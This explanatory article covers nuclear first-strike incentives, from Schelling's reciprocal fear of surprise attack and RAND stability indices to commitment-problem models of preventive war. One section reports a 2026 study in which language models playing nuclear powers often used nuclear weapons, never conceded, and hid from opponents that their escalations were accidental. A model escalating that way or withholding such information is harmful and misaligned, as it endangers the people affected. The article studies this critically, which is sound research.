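# Nuclear First-Strike Incentives from Real and Imagined Technological Leads

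## What a first strike is, and what it means to be ahead

A nuclear first strike is an attack with nuclear weapons that a state launches before its opponent has used any. Strategists usually use the term more narrowly, for an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces and command system before it can retaliate. No state has attempted such an attack; the United States used atomic bombs in 1945 against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. But fear of one has influenced where nuclear states keep their weapons, how many they build and how quickly they can launch them.

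The chances of a successful first strike depend on capabilities that engineers can improve, such as missile accuracy and submarine detection. A state has a technological lead when it has a militarily important technology before its rival does, or has a much better version of it. Such a lead may change either state's reasons for attacking, and so may a lead that the rival only imagines.

### Striking first and striking back

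As US secretary of defense, Robert McNamara (1967) pointed out in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that "first-strike capability" is ambiguous. It could mean simply the ability to attack first, which every nuclear state has. In normal use, he explained, it means "the elimination of the attacked nation's retaliatory second-strike forces". An attack that achieved this would be a disarming strike, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate on a scale the attacker would find unacceptable. The victim might still have a few weapons left, and the attacker would have to judge whether it could bear the damage they would do.

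Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities. In his *"No Cities"* speech, McNamara (1962) stated a broader aim, the "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". In *Strategic Stability*, a collection edited by Colby and Gerson (2013), Michael Gerson contrasts two early views of the choice between these targets, both from books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie thought the atomic bomb was chiefly a threat to cities and saw little use in a surprise attack, since the victim would retaliate in kind. William Borden expected a duel between air bases, in which a surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could be decisive. In Gerson's reading, later strategists worried about the kind of attack Borden described, and the remedy was the threat of retaliation that Brodie described.

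That remedy is a second-strike capability, meaning forces and command links that would survive an attack and could still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) listed conditions that must all be met for retaliation to succeed. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, and it must survive the attack. Leaders must still be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. The bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

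Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He was arguing against views like that of the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that Soviet aggression would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, each with its own missile, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He put the chance of any one of the bombers surviving so large an attack at about one in a million, even if they were kept at ten separate places in very strong shelters.

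McNamara's Pentagon put numbers on how much damage would be unacceptable. Two of his aides, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recalled that McNamara judged it sufficient to be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This was an untestable judgment about how much loss Soviet leaders would tolerate. McNamara said in 1967 that 400 weapons, each averaging more than a megaton, would kill over a third of the Soviet population if they reached the Soviet Union, and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Leaving aside losses to air defences, a Soviet attack would have had to destroy over four-fifths of the alert weapons to leave fewer than 400.

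When both sides have an assured second-strike capability, the situation is usually called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a 2019 study of autonomous weapons, adds that MAD prevails when each side *recognises* that both have this capability. A retaliatory force does not deter an enemy who does not know about it or does not believe in it.

### When a balance is stable

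In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) turned these ideas into a test. A nuclear balance counts as stable only if neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's "ability to strike back". Two equally armed sides can fail this test. Schelling gave the example of gunfighters in the Old West, whose revolvers let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Each had a strong reason to draw first, which would disappear if both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim.

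The test changes how one counts weapons. Schelling observed that if a state must plan on being hit first, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. He made a similar calculation for missiles. Suppose the defender needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. The attacker fires all its missiles at once and cannot see which have hit. To cut a force of 200 below 100, it needs slightly more than 200 missiles. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. In general, the attacker needs about *N* × log₂(*N*/100) missiles to reduce a force of *N* to 100.

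Schelling concluded that a numerical lead of two or three to one might give dominance when both arsenals are small, but that large arsenals might require ten to one. The same arithmetic can be extended to a lead in quality. If better guidance raised the chance of a kill from one-half to three-quarters, 400 attacking missiles would achieve what had taken 800.

Governments came to accept much of this reasoning. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union committed to removing "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by prioritizing "highly survivable systems". However, the term "strategic stability" never gained a settled meaning. James Acton notes in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that officials use it for anything from peaceful relations in general to the absence of reasons to use nuclear weapons first.

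Crisis stability, the more exact term, is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems near. Acton defines it more narrowly, calling a crisis stable when fear of an imminent nuclear attack gives neither government a real or perceived reason to launch one itself. He also warns against judging crisis stability by the hardware alone, because panic, bad advice and misunderstanding can push leaders towards an attack that the technical balance would not justify.

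*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, gives a simple measure of instability. Let D₁ be the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, and D₂ the damage it could still do after a Soviet attack on its forces. The Soviet penalty for waiting is D₁ − D₂. If d₁ and d₂ are the corresponding damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States, instability is (D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂). It is large when both sides' forces are vulnerable, and zero when either side would lose nothing by waiting.

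By this measure, the years of American nuclear monopoly were stable, because the Soviet Union could do no nuclear damage whether it moved first or second. They were unstable by Schelling's test, since the United States could have struck without fear of a nuclear reply. The product measures only mutual fear of being hit, so it leaves out one-sided advantages and worries about how the balance will look in five years.

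### Preemptive and preventive strikes

That worry about the future distinguishes a preventive strike, in which a state attacks now because it expects the balance of power to turn against it later, from a preemptive strike, in which a state attacks because it thinks the enemy is about to. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, is the standard example of preemption. Its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was not about to attack, but Israel did not want to face a nuclear-armed Iraq. Israel used conventional weapons both times.

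The difference matters for the study of technology because preemption and prevention rest on different information. A leader considering preemption uses radar, intercepted messages and the movements of forces to judge what the enemy will do within hours or days. Prevention depends on a forecast of relative strength, perhaps years ahead, and can tempt a state even when its rival shows no sign of preparing an attack. Better protection for missiles and bombers weakens the case for preemption, but it may not reassure a government that expects its rival to overcome that protection eventually.

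Officials do not use the labels consistently, partly because international law is more tolerant of preemption than of prevention, so the name a government gives its action is weak evidence of its motive. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense* treated the distinction as central to whether the strikes were lawful. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examined the American argument that the threat from Iran was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, which would probably respond against American bases.

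### Kinds of technological lead

The meaning of "ahead" is no clearer. Wohlstetter, who by his own account invented the distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces, complained in RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation* (1968) that "superiority" and "parity" were too vague to guide the design of a force. A country may lead in knowledge, tested prototypes, numbers deployed or trained use, and still be weak in another of these.

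Knowledge is the hardest to observe from outside. In a 1956 book on atomic strategy, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had done military analysis during the war, thought it unlikely that the United States had found a way to make hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile. It had, and Wohlstetter remarked that this secret invalidated Blackett's calculations. Observation is even harder when there is little hardware to photograph. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that artificial intelligence, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that rivals are therefore likely to disagree about its effect on the balance of power.

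A successful prototype proves that a device can work, but not when it will be available, what it will cost or how many can be made. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early claims about new aircraft and missiles and found large errors, almost all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957.

Deployed numbers are easier to compare but can still mislead. According to Colby and Gerson, the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120. Yet the American war plan involved moving bombers to overseas bases, where they stood close together beside their fuel. Wohlstetter calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers moved there. That number matches the entire Soviet stockpile of 1953, and the Soviet Union would have had to deliver every bomb. Still, the United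 States lacked a secure means of striking back despite having almost ten times as many warheads.

Trained use covers what crews, commanders and communications can do on an ordinary day. Wohlstetter worked out from congressional testimony that America's strategic bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about four percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people in the late 1950s believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. New technology widens the gap between having equipment and using it competently. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that armed forces may not yet have fully fielded such tools, and that users with little experience of them swing between trusting them too little and trusting them too much.

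A technological lead weakens a rival's nuclear deterrent only if it reduces the retaliation the rival could deliver after an attack. Such a lead would make it harder for the rival to clear Wohlstetter's hurdles. Better sensors might find mobile missiles and submarines, so that fewer would survive. A cyberattack might cut leaders off from their forces. Missile defences might stop the weapons that remained. A lead in tanks or fighter aircraft may win a conventional war without reducing the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two weapons that advanced AI might produce: a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure and bring sweeping advantages but leave its nuclear deterrent intact, and a defence that would eliminate the country's ability to strike back.

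Some leads make a first strike less attractive to both sides. Schelling counted missile submarines among them, provided they stayed hard to find, because a country whose submarines can safely wait does not need to shoot first. He even doubted that the United States should want to be the only country with invulnerable submarines, because the Soviet Union would lose one of its main reasons to attack if it no longer feared an American attack.

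The stage a lead has reached also affects which kind of strike it might encourage. Knowledge and prototypes cannot yet destroy missiles, so they mainly affect expectations and strengthen the motive for a preventive strike. Capabilities that forces have deployed and practised using can determine what would survive an attack now, so they matter for preemption. Cyberweapons fit this division poorly because a secret way into a command network may need no visible deployment.

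### Three routes to an incentive

The claim that technology can create an incentive for a nuclear first strike has three versions, all of which had supporters early in the Cold War. In one, rivals acquire a technology at about the same time. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that set much of early American Cold War strategy, warned that if the Soviet Union could nullify American atomic superiority with a surprise attack, two large arsenals might serve "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war".

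A real lead gives each side different reasons to act. The state ahead may want to use its advantage before it fades, while the state behind may fear attack or permanent inferiority. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told President Eisenhower that for a few years from about 1956 the United States alone would have large numbers of multimegaton weapons. The panel expected the country to emerge from a war a "battered victor", even after a Soviet surprise attack. As Colby and Gerson recount, it recommended further study of how best to use that period.

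The remaining version involves a false gap, a lead that one side believes its rival has but that does not exist or is greatly exaggerated. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that the "missile gap" of the late 1950s was one. A government acts on its estimate of the enemy, so an imaginary lead can produce the same fears as a real one. Acton's definition of crisis stability covers this by including incentives that a state merely perceives.

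A first-strike incentive is anything that makes striking look better, relative to waiting, than it did before, though waiting may still look far better. Acton stresses that political conflict drives states towards war and that fear of an enemy's first strike has never led to the use of nuclear weapons. That fear has, however, shaped war plans. Soviet plans in the 1960s relied entirely on preempting an American attack, and early American plans also relied heavily on preemption.

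Scholars disagree about how much military technology contributes to war. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin described the superpowers as to some extent "trapped by our military technology". Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, replies that Schelling and like-minded strategists often relied on a simplistic reading of history, and that the United States pursued both nuclear coercion and stability although the two aims conflicted. Because no nuclear first strike has occurred, researchers have to rely on war plans, alerts, deployments and what leaders said to one another in private, supplemented by models and wargames.

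## Striking first for fear of being struck

A government that doesn't want a war may still launch a preemptive strike, only because it believes the enemy is about to attack. The enemy may be thinking the same. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to work out whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it.

Schelling later illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and a householder who realises this has a reason to shoot first.

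### A worked example

Suppose that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 40 units if it strikes first, because the victim will retaliate with whatever survives, and 100 if it is struck first. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, the state loses 100 × *p* on average if it waits. If it strikes, it loses 40 whether or not the rival was going to attack. The state therefore does better to strike once *p* is above 40 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

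Now suppose that state A develops sensors that can find most of state B's mobile missiles. B could do less damage in reply, so A's expected loss from striking first falls from 40 to 10, and its threshold for attacking falls to 10 percent. A still prefers peace and has no new quarrel with B, but a much weaker suspicion that B is about to strike would now lead A to attack.

B can work this out. It does not know how frightened A is, but suppose it thinks A's estimate of the danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 percent. Before the new sensors, A would have attacked only if its estimate was in the top fifth of that range. B therefore put the chance of an attack at 20 percent, below its own threshold of 40 percent, and waited. With the sensors, A will attack if its estimate is in the top four-fifths, so B now puts the chance at 80 percent and strikes. A can follow the same reasoning,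 so it has to expect B's attack even if it was calm before.

So far B's threshold for striking has stayed at 40 percent, and only its estimate of the danger has changed. But the threshold falls if A's sensors also make being struck first worse for B, for example by leaving B with nothing to bargain with afterwards. If that harm rises from 100 to 200, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

Colby and Gerson quote a top-secret 1947 report in which a board of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the value of surprise had grown "with every increase in the potency of weapons".

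### Whether fear feeds on itself

Schelling built a model to test whether mutual suspicion always grows as each side's fear adds to the other's. He found that suspicion did not grow this way if both players were rational and knew the odds.

In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each player. A player who surprises a waiting rival gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5, while both get 0 if they attack together. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a basic reason to attack. Schelling then gave each player some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

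If the chance is 20 percent for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking a waiting rival is worth 0.1, so both attack and get nothing. An enforceable promise to wait would have left both slightly better off. In this example, both wait when the chance is below 50 percent and attack when it is above.

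When two players are not equally likely to attack irrationally, one dangerous player is enough to cause a war. Suppose the first player has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the second a 20 percent chance. The second will attack in self-defence. The first would rather wait, but it knows the second will attack, so it attacks as well.

In each of these cases, either the original danger is large enough to make someone attack, in which case everyone does, or it is too small and the players' fears of each other's fears add nothing to it. The model has no middle range in which the danger spirals from 10 percent to 15 and then to 25.

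Schelling got the same result when the players moved in turn, but in that version the length of the crisis can matter. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking irrationally at each of its turns, the chance that it does so at some point is 49 percent over thirteen turns and 51 percent over fourteen. If the threshold for striking first is 50 percent, a player facing fourteen such turns should attack immediately.

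Schelling got a true spiral of fear only after he changed his assumption about how people decide. In the revised version, a nervous householder becomes more likely to shoot as he becomes more frightened, rather than calculating whether to shoot. The burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly, since its members may vote to strike at different levels of fear and the result may depend on who is present.

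Even a calm and united government can get into a spiral of fear with a rival if it relies on an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of birds for one. With the same equipment, a government that requires less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms. As it grows more worried about a surprise attack, it will accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has a reason to accept more false alarms too.

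Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of a false alarm for every point the other side adds. If something then raises one side's risk by a point, that side ends up about 1.3 points higher and the other about 0.7. If each side adds more than a point for every point the other adds, the process does not stop by itself. Schelling noted that higher alert could also slow the process. A rival on higher alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences, and this may persuade a government to demand more evidence instead of less.

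The new sensors in the earlier example also make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B is attacking, and then receives an alarm that is three times as likely during an attack as at other times. The chance rises to about 14 percent. A would wait if its threshold for launching were 40 percent, but would launch if it were 10 percent. Prior suspicion, like that surrounding the Soviet alert of 1983, makes any alarm more persuasive.

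Both sides would gain from agreeing to be slower to respond, but neither could easily check that the other had kept the agreement. Inspectors who can count a government's radars still cannot see how long it has decided to wait before believing a warning from them. Schelling therefore suggested that states make visible changes. A state might pay to improve its rival's warning system, or give up some of its own ability to achieve surprise.

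In one of his examples, a state benefits from giving up that ability. The rival has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally, and the state has a 20 percent chance. If the state could surprise its rival, attacking would be worth 0.2 to it and waiting 0.12. It would attack, the rival would foresee this and attack too, and both would end up with nothing. If the state could never surprise its rival, attacking would be worth 0 and waiting 0.08, so both would wait. A state with a technological lead could likewise be safer if it visibly limited the threat that lead posed to its rival's retaliatory forces.

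### Putting a number on the pressure to strike

In the 1980s, RAND analysts tried to measure this pressure for the real American and Soviet arsenals. *First-Strike Stability*, a 1989 RAND report by Glenn Kent and David Thaler, defines the term as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. Kent and Thaler simulate a nuclear exchange twice, once with each side attacking first, and convert the damage into costs.

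For each side, the index takes the cost of striking first and divides it by the cost of being struck first. It then multiplies the two ratios:

stability = (C₁ / C₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are one side's costs of going first and second, and c₁ and c₂ are the other's. A result near 1 means neither side would gain much by going first, while a result near 0 means at least one side would gain a great deal.

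Each ratio is the same as the threshold in the worked example. Before A has its sensors, the index is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The sensors reduce it to 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. If both sides had forces so secure that each would suffer losses of 95 by going first and 100 by going second, the index would be about 0.9. The index is also low when the danger is one-sided. If A's ratio is 0.1 and B has nothing to gain by going first, so that its ratio is 1, the index is 0.1.

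The RAND studies found the balance between American and Soviet forces fairly stable at the time. Kent, DeValk and Thaler's *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988) also warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and the way they were based mattered more than the total. For instance, if both sides cut their submarines but kept vulnerable missiles that carried several warheads, they would have fewer weapons but more reason to fire them early.

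Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the method to missile defences covering a whole country. They again found stability robust, but concluded that it would generally decline if either superpower built such defences in competition with the other's missiles. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike. It would therefore reduce the expected harm from striking first by more than it reduced the expected harm from striking second.

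The index is seriously limited as a guide to what leaders would do because it compares striking first with striking second and leaves out peace. A state that would lose 40 million people by striking first and 100 million by being struck first has the same ratio as one that would lose only 40 and 100 people. The index can show which of two arsenals would put more pressure on leaders who fear an attack, but it doesn't measure how likely either side thinks an attack is.

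### Why an advantage may not produce a strike

Leaders who would gain by striking first can still decide not to fight. According to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, preemptive war happens when the advantage of striking first exceeds the costs of war, so that no peaceful settlement can satisfy both sides.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 20. If striking first gave no advantage and each had an even chance of winning, each could expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both could accept any division that gave each at least 30. If whoever struck first would win 60 percent of the time, each could expect 40 from attacking first and would demand at least that much, which leaves a narrower range of possible deals. At 70 percent, both would accept only an even split. Above 70 percent, no division would satisfy both, and each would have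 a reason to attack before the other did.

Game Theory 101 adds that advantages this large are rare, but that smaller ones narrow the range of settlements, which makes other kinds of war more likely. A nuclear war would normally harm the attacker far more than surprise could benefit it, but this depends on the victim being able to retaliate. A technology that could disarm the victim would increase the advantage of going first and also remove most of the harm to the attacker.

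A frightened state may also be able to back down. Suppose that in the worked example A could end the danger by making a concession that would lose it 30. Before the sensors, A would lose 40 by striking first, so it should never strike, even if it is certain that B will attack. Once the sensors have reduced the loss from striking to 10, A does better by striking than by conceding. The first-strike advantage existed before the sensors, but it became dangerous only when striking became better than conceding.

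Conceding works only if it removes the threat. If B is about to attack because it fears for its missiles, A's withdrawal from a disputed province may not reassure B, since A would still have the sensors. A promise by A to limit how it uses the sensors might help more, if B could verify that A was keeping it.

### Wars that began from fear

Preemptive wars, which states start because they fear being attacked, appear to be rare. According to the Carnegie Council, a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War.

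One of these three cases is disputed. *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”* (Kurtulus, 2007) challenges the usual description of the 1967 war as preemptive, arguing that a preemptive war must meet three conditions, one of which involves an acute crisis.

Reiter's count is the best evidence that leaders seldom go to war from fear of an imminent attack alone. It covers decisions by real governments facing very high stakes, which no experiment can reproduce. But none of the three wars had nuclear weapons on both sides, and none of the attackers could hope to destroy a nuclear arsenal within hours. A list of wars also leaves out crises in which leaders came close to striking but held back.

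Preemption may also be rare partly because governments have worked to reduce the incentive for it. In his foreword to the collection by Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalled that the United States kept some bombers in the air and gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile would take to arrive. It relied instead on Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. McNamara told senators he was pleased that the Soviet Union was also protecting its forces. A low rate of preemptive war under these precautions is weak evidence about what would happen if a new technology defeated them.

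### A first-strike game played for money

Experiments can separate motives that are usually hard to tell apart in historical cases. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of people built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, could expect much less in later rounds, and could no longer deactivate the attacker. The attack therefore modeled a disarming strike that left the victim unable to retaliate.

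A player might attack out of spite or from fear that the other player was spiteful. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to tell these motives apart and to measure the effect of trust. They found no sign of pure spite, but players strongly feared it in others. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

This is close to the case of the burglar and the householder, where neither wants to shoot but each worries that the other does. It supports one assumption of the reciprocal-fear argument, that people can overestimate a stranger's hostility and act on the mistake. It also makes the players in Schelling's model look less typical, since they are calm and both know the true chance of an unprovoked attack.

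The game is weaker evidence of how often leaders would act on such fears. Its players risked money, whereas a president would risk millions of lives and would have advisers, allies and years of experience with the opponent. Deactivation also carried no danger of retaliation, so the experiment represents a world where a perfect disarming strike is already technically possible.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

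In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced the human players with AI. Three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models, all since replaced by newer versions, played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

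In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents turned a less extreme action into the most extreme one.

One of the seven scenarios was built on fear of a first strike. It told each model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act would mean "certain destruction". The models responded differently:

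| Model | Behaviour in the first-strike scenario |
|---|---|
| Gemini | In a game against GPT-5.2, chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | In a game against Gemini, chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war on turn 5 |
| Claude | In a game against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, then escalated gradually and won |

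Gemini's reasoning resembled Schelling's burglar problem. GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, and Gemini took these warnings, which may have been meant to deter, as cover for preparations to attack. But Gemini also noted that GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons on a growing scale, so Gemini's own attack was not strictly a first strike. Claude, by contrast, pointed out on its first turn that its intelligence about the enemy had significant gaps and that acting on this intelligence could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent.

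The scenario is a poor test of whether fear alone leads to a strike, because any rational player who believed the briefing would attack. In the terms of the worked example, the models were told that *p* was close to 100 percent and that they would lose little by going first. How far they believed this varied. The rules of the game also did not match the briefing. Even an all-out exchange destroyed only about 18 percent of nuclear forces per turn before adjustments for relative strength, so a single attack could not disarm anyone. Players usually won by gaining territory.

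Across all 21 games, no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. If leaders behaved like this, the possibility of backing down would not restrain a first strike. Accidents caused unintended escalation in 18 of the games. The model responsible had information that the escalation was unintended but never shared it with its opponent, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. This kind of mistake could start Schelling's spiral of false alarms.

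Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings statistically. The models also had no lives to lose, and they had learned from human writing that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy. Their choices may reflect the arguments common in that writing more than what a frightened president would do. The games are better evidence about the advice a government might get if it consulted such models in a crisis, and about how much that advice could depend on the wording of an intelligence briefing.

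## Striking before the balance of power shifts

A state that has nothing to fear from its rival today may still consider attacking because the rival will be stronger in five years. War destroys things the two could have shared, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off than fighting. It is therefore puzzling that they do not make a deal.

### Promises a rising state cannot keep

The usual explanation for such a strike is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, so a bargain that would avoid war fails. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a deal. It can arise even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) quotes Fearon's conclusion that the declining state attacks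 because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it fears a later attack.

Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields 100 a year. Each values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1,000 today. A war would destroy a fifth of that and give the rest to the winner. A has a 90 percent chance of winning now, but only a 50 percent chance from next year on.

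If they fight now, A can expect 90 percent of 800, or 720, and B can expect 80. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 75 a year forever, worth 750 to A and 250 to B. But from next year B could expect 40 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 25. Without a war, A can count on at most 100 this year and 60 a year after that, worth 640 in total. This is less than the 720 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 70 percent, it could count on 784 and would keep the peace.

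*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that war follows when the rising state's expected gain from fighting grows, within one period, by more than the amount peace would save. In the example, B's expected gain rises by 280, from 80 to 360 (the present value of 400 a year from now), while peace would save only 200. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 90 to 50 percent in four equal yearly steps, B's expected gain would never rise by more than 64 in a year, and the two states could keep adjusting their bargain.

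Powell shows that preemption works the same way. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power to the rival.

### A model of catching up

In the example, both sides know exactly when power will shift, but with a new weapon they can only guess. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built a model around that uncertainty. State A has a new military technology that state B lacks, and the two are dividing benefits worth 1 in each period. One state proposes a division, and the other can accept it, reject it peacefully or go to war. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, but war lowers both sides' payoffs in that period and every later one, by *cA* for A and *cB* for B. If there is no war, B has a chance λ of acquiring the technology before the next period.

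A's chance of winning a war is *p10* while it alone has the technology and *p11* once both have it. The discount factor δ is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, A attacks if

*p10* − *cA* + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × (*p10* − *p11*) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × (*cA* + *cB*)

The first two terms are what A can expect from war in each period. The 1 on the right is the most B can offer, which is to give up everything until it catches up. The other terms compare the power A would lose with the costs of war. Both matter more if B is likely to catch up soon or A cares a lot about the future.

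Let *p10* be 0.9, *p11* 0.5, both costs 0.1 and δ 0.9. The left side is 0.8 + 3.6λ and the right side is 1 + 1.8λ, so A attacks once λ exceeds about 0.11. Adding up all future periods gives the same threshold. War is worth 8 to A. If λ is 5 percent, B's best offer is worth about 8.8, so A accepts it. If λ is 20 percent, the same offer is worth only about 7.4 because B will probably withdraw it sooner, so A attacks.

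The threshold rises steeply with the cost of war:

| Cost of war to each side | A attacks if B's chance of catching up next period is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 percent |
| 0.10 | 11 percent |
| 0.15 | 28 percent |
| 0.18 | 78 percent |
| 0.25 | Never |

In the last row, the left side is 0.65 + 3.6λ and the right side is 1 + 4.5λ, which is always larger, so A would not attack even if B were certain to catch up next period. In general, A attacks only if the fall in its chance of winning is greater than the two sides' combined costs.

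The model leaves out several ways of avoiding this choice. Neither side can affect how fast the technology spreads, and they cannot agree to give it up because neither could detect cheating. A also cannot launch a limited raid on B's laboratories. Bas and Coe argue that a raid would be tempting for the same reasons as a war. It would probably be less destructive, but A might have to repeat it.

No technology can change the probability of winning by more than 1, so in the model A should let B catch up if the combined costs of war are as large as everything in dispute, however large A's lead and however soon it will end. A rival that already has a second-strike capability can impose costs on that scale, since few disputes are worth the loss of several cities. American presidents seem to have reasoned this way. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes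 from the historical record that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance either achievable or safe.

The exception is a disarming capability, which would lower *cA* as well as raise *p10*. Bas and Coe, however, keep the costs of war fixed regardless of who has the technology. If the capability cut both sides' costs to 0.1, the 11 percent threshold would apply again. The state with the lead would also be tempted to strike quickly, because its rival would be trying to make its forces safe again.

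### Why the leading state waits and the laggard hides

So far λ has stayed constant, but a weapons programme usually gets closer to success each year. When Bas and Coe let λ rise over time, the incentive to attack rose too. A leading state that would eventually go to war may therefore wait, because it would rather suffer the losses of war later, but it risks the laggard succeeding before it attacks.

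Secrecy increases that risk. A leading state that can follow every step of the laggard's programme can wait until success is certain within the year and then attack, so the laggard never gets the weapon. But suppose the leading state sees nothing and knows only that the programme will succeed in one of the years from the fifth to the fourteenth, each equally likely. At the start of the fifth year, the chance of success within the year is one in ten. If there is still no weapon by the start of the tenth year, it is one in five. A leading state that would attack only once the chance reached one in five would wait until then, and half the time the laggard would already have the weapon.

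The laggard therefore gains from hiding its progress even when everyone knows the programme exists. Announcing slow progress does not convince the leading state, because a laggard close to success would say the same. Inspections are more convincing, and a laggard whose work is going badly may need them to avoid an attack, while one that is nearly finished has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. But the leading state cannot safely treat secrecy as proof of success, because a laggard may also hide its progress in the early years, when it has achieved little.

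### When the laggard would strike

Powell's rule applies to any state that expects to lose power, including one that is already behind. In the dispute over the province, suppose the laggard has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now but expects the leading state's next advance to reduce this to zero. Fighting now is worth 320 to the laggard. If it waits, it can count on at most 100 this year and, in each later year, 20, the amount the leading state would give up to avoid a destructive war that it was sure to win. Waiting is worth at most 280 altogether, so the laggard attacks.

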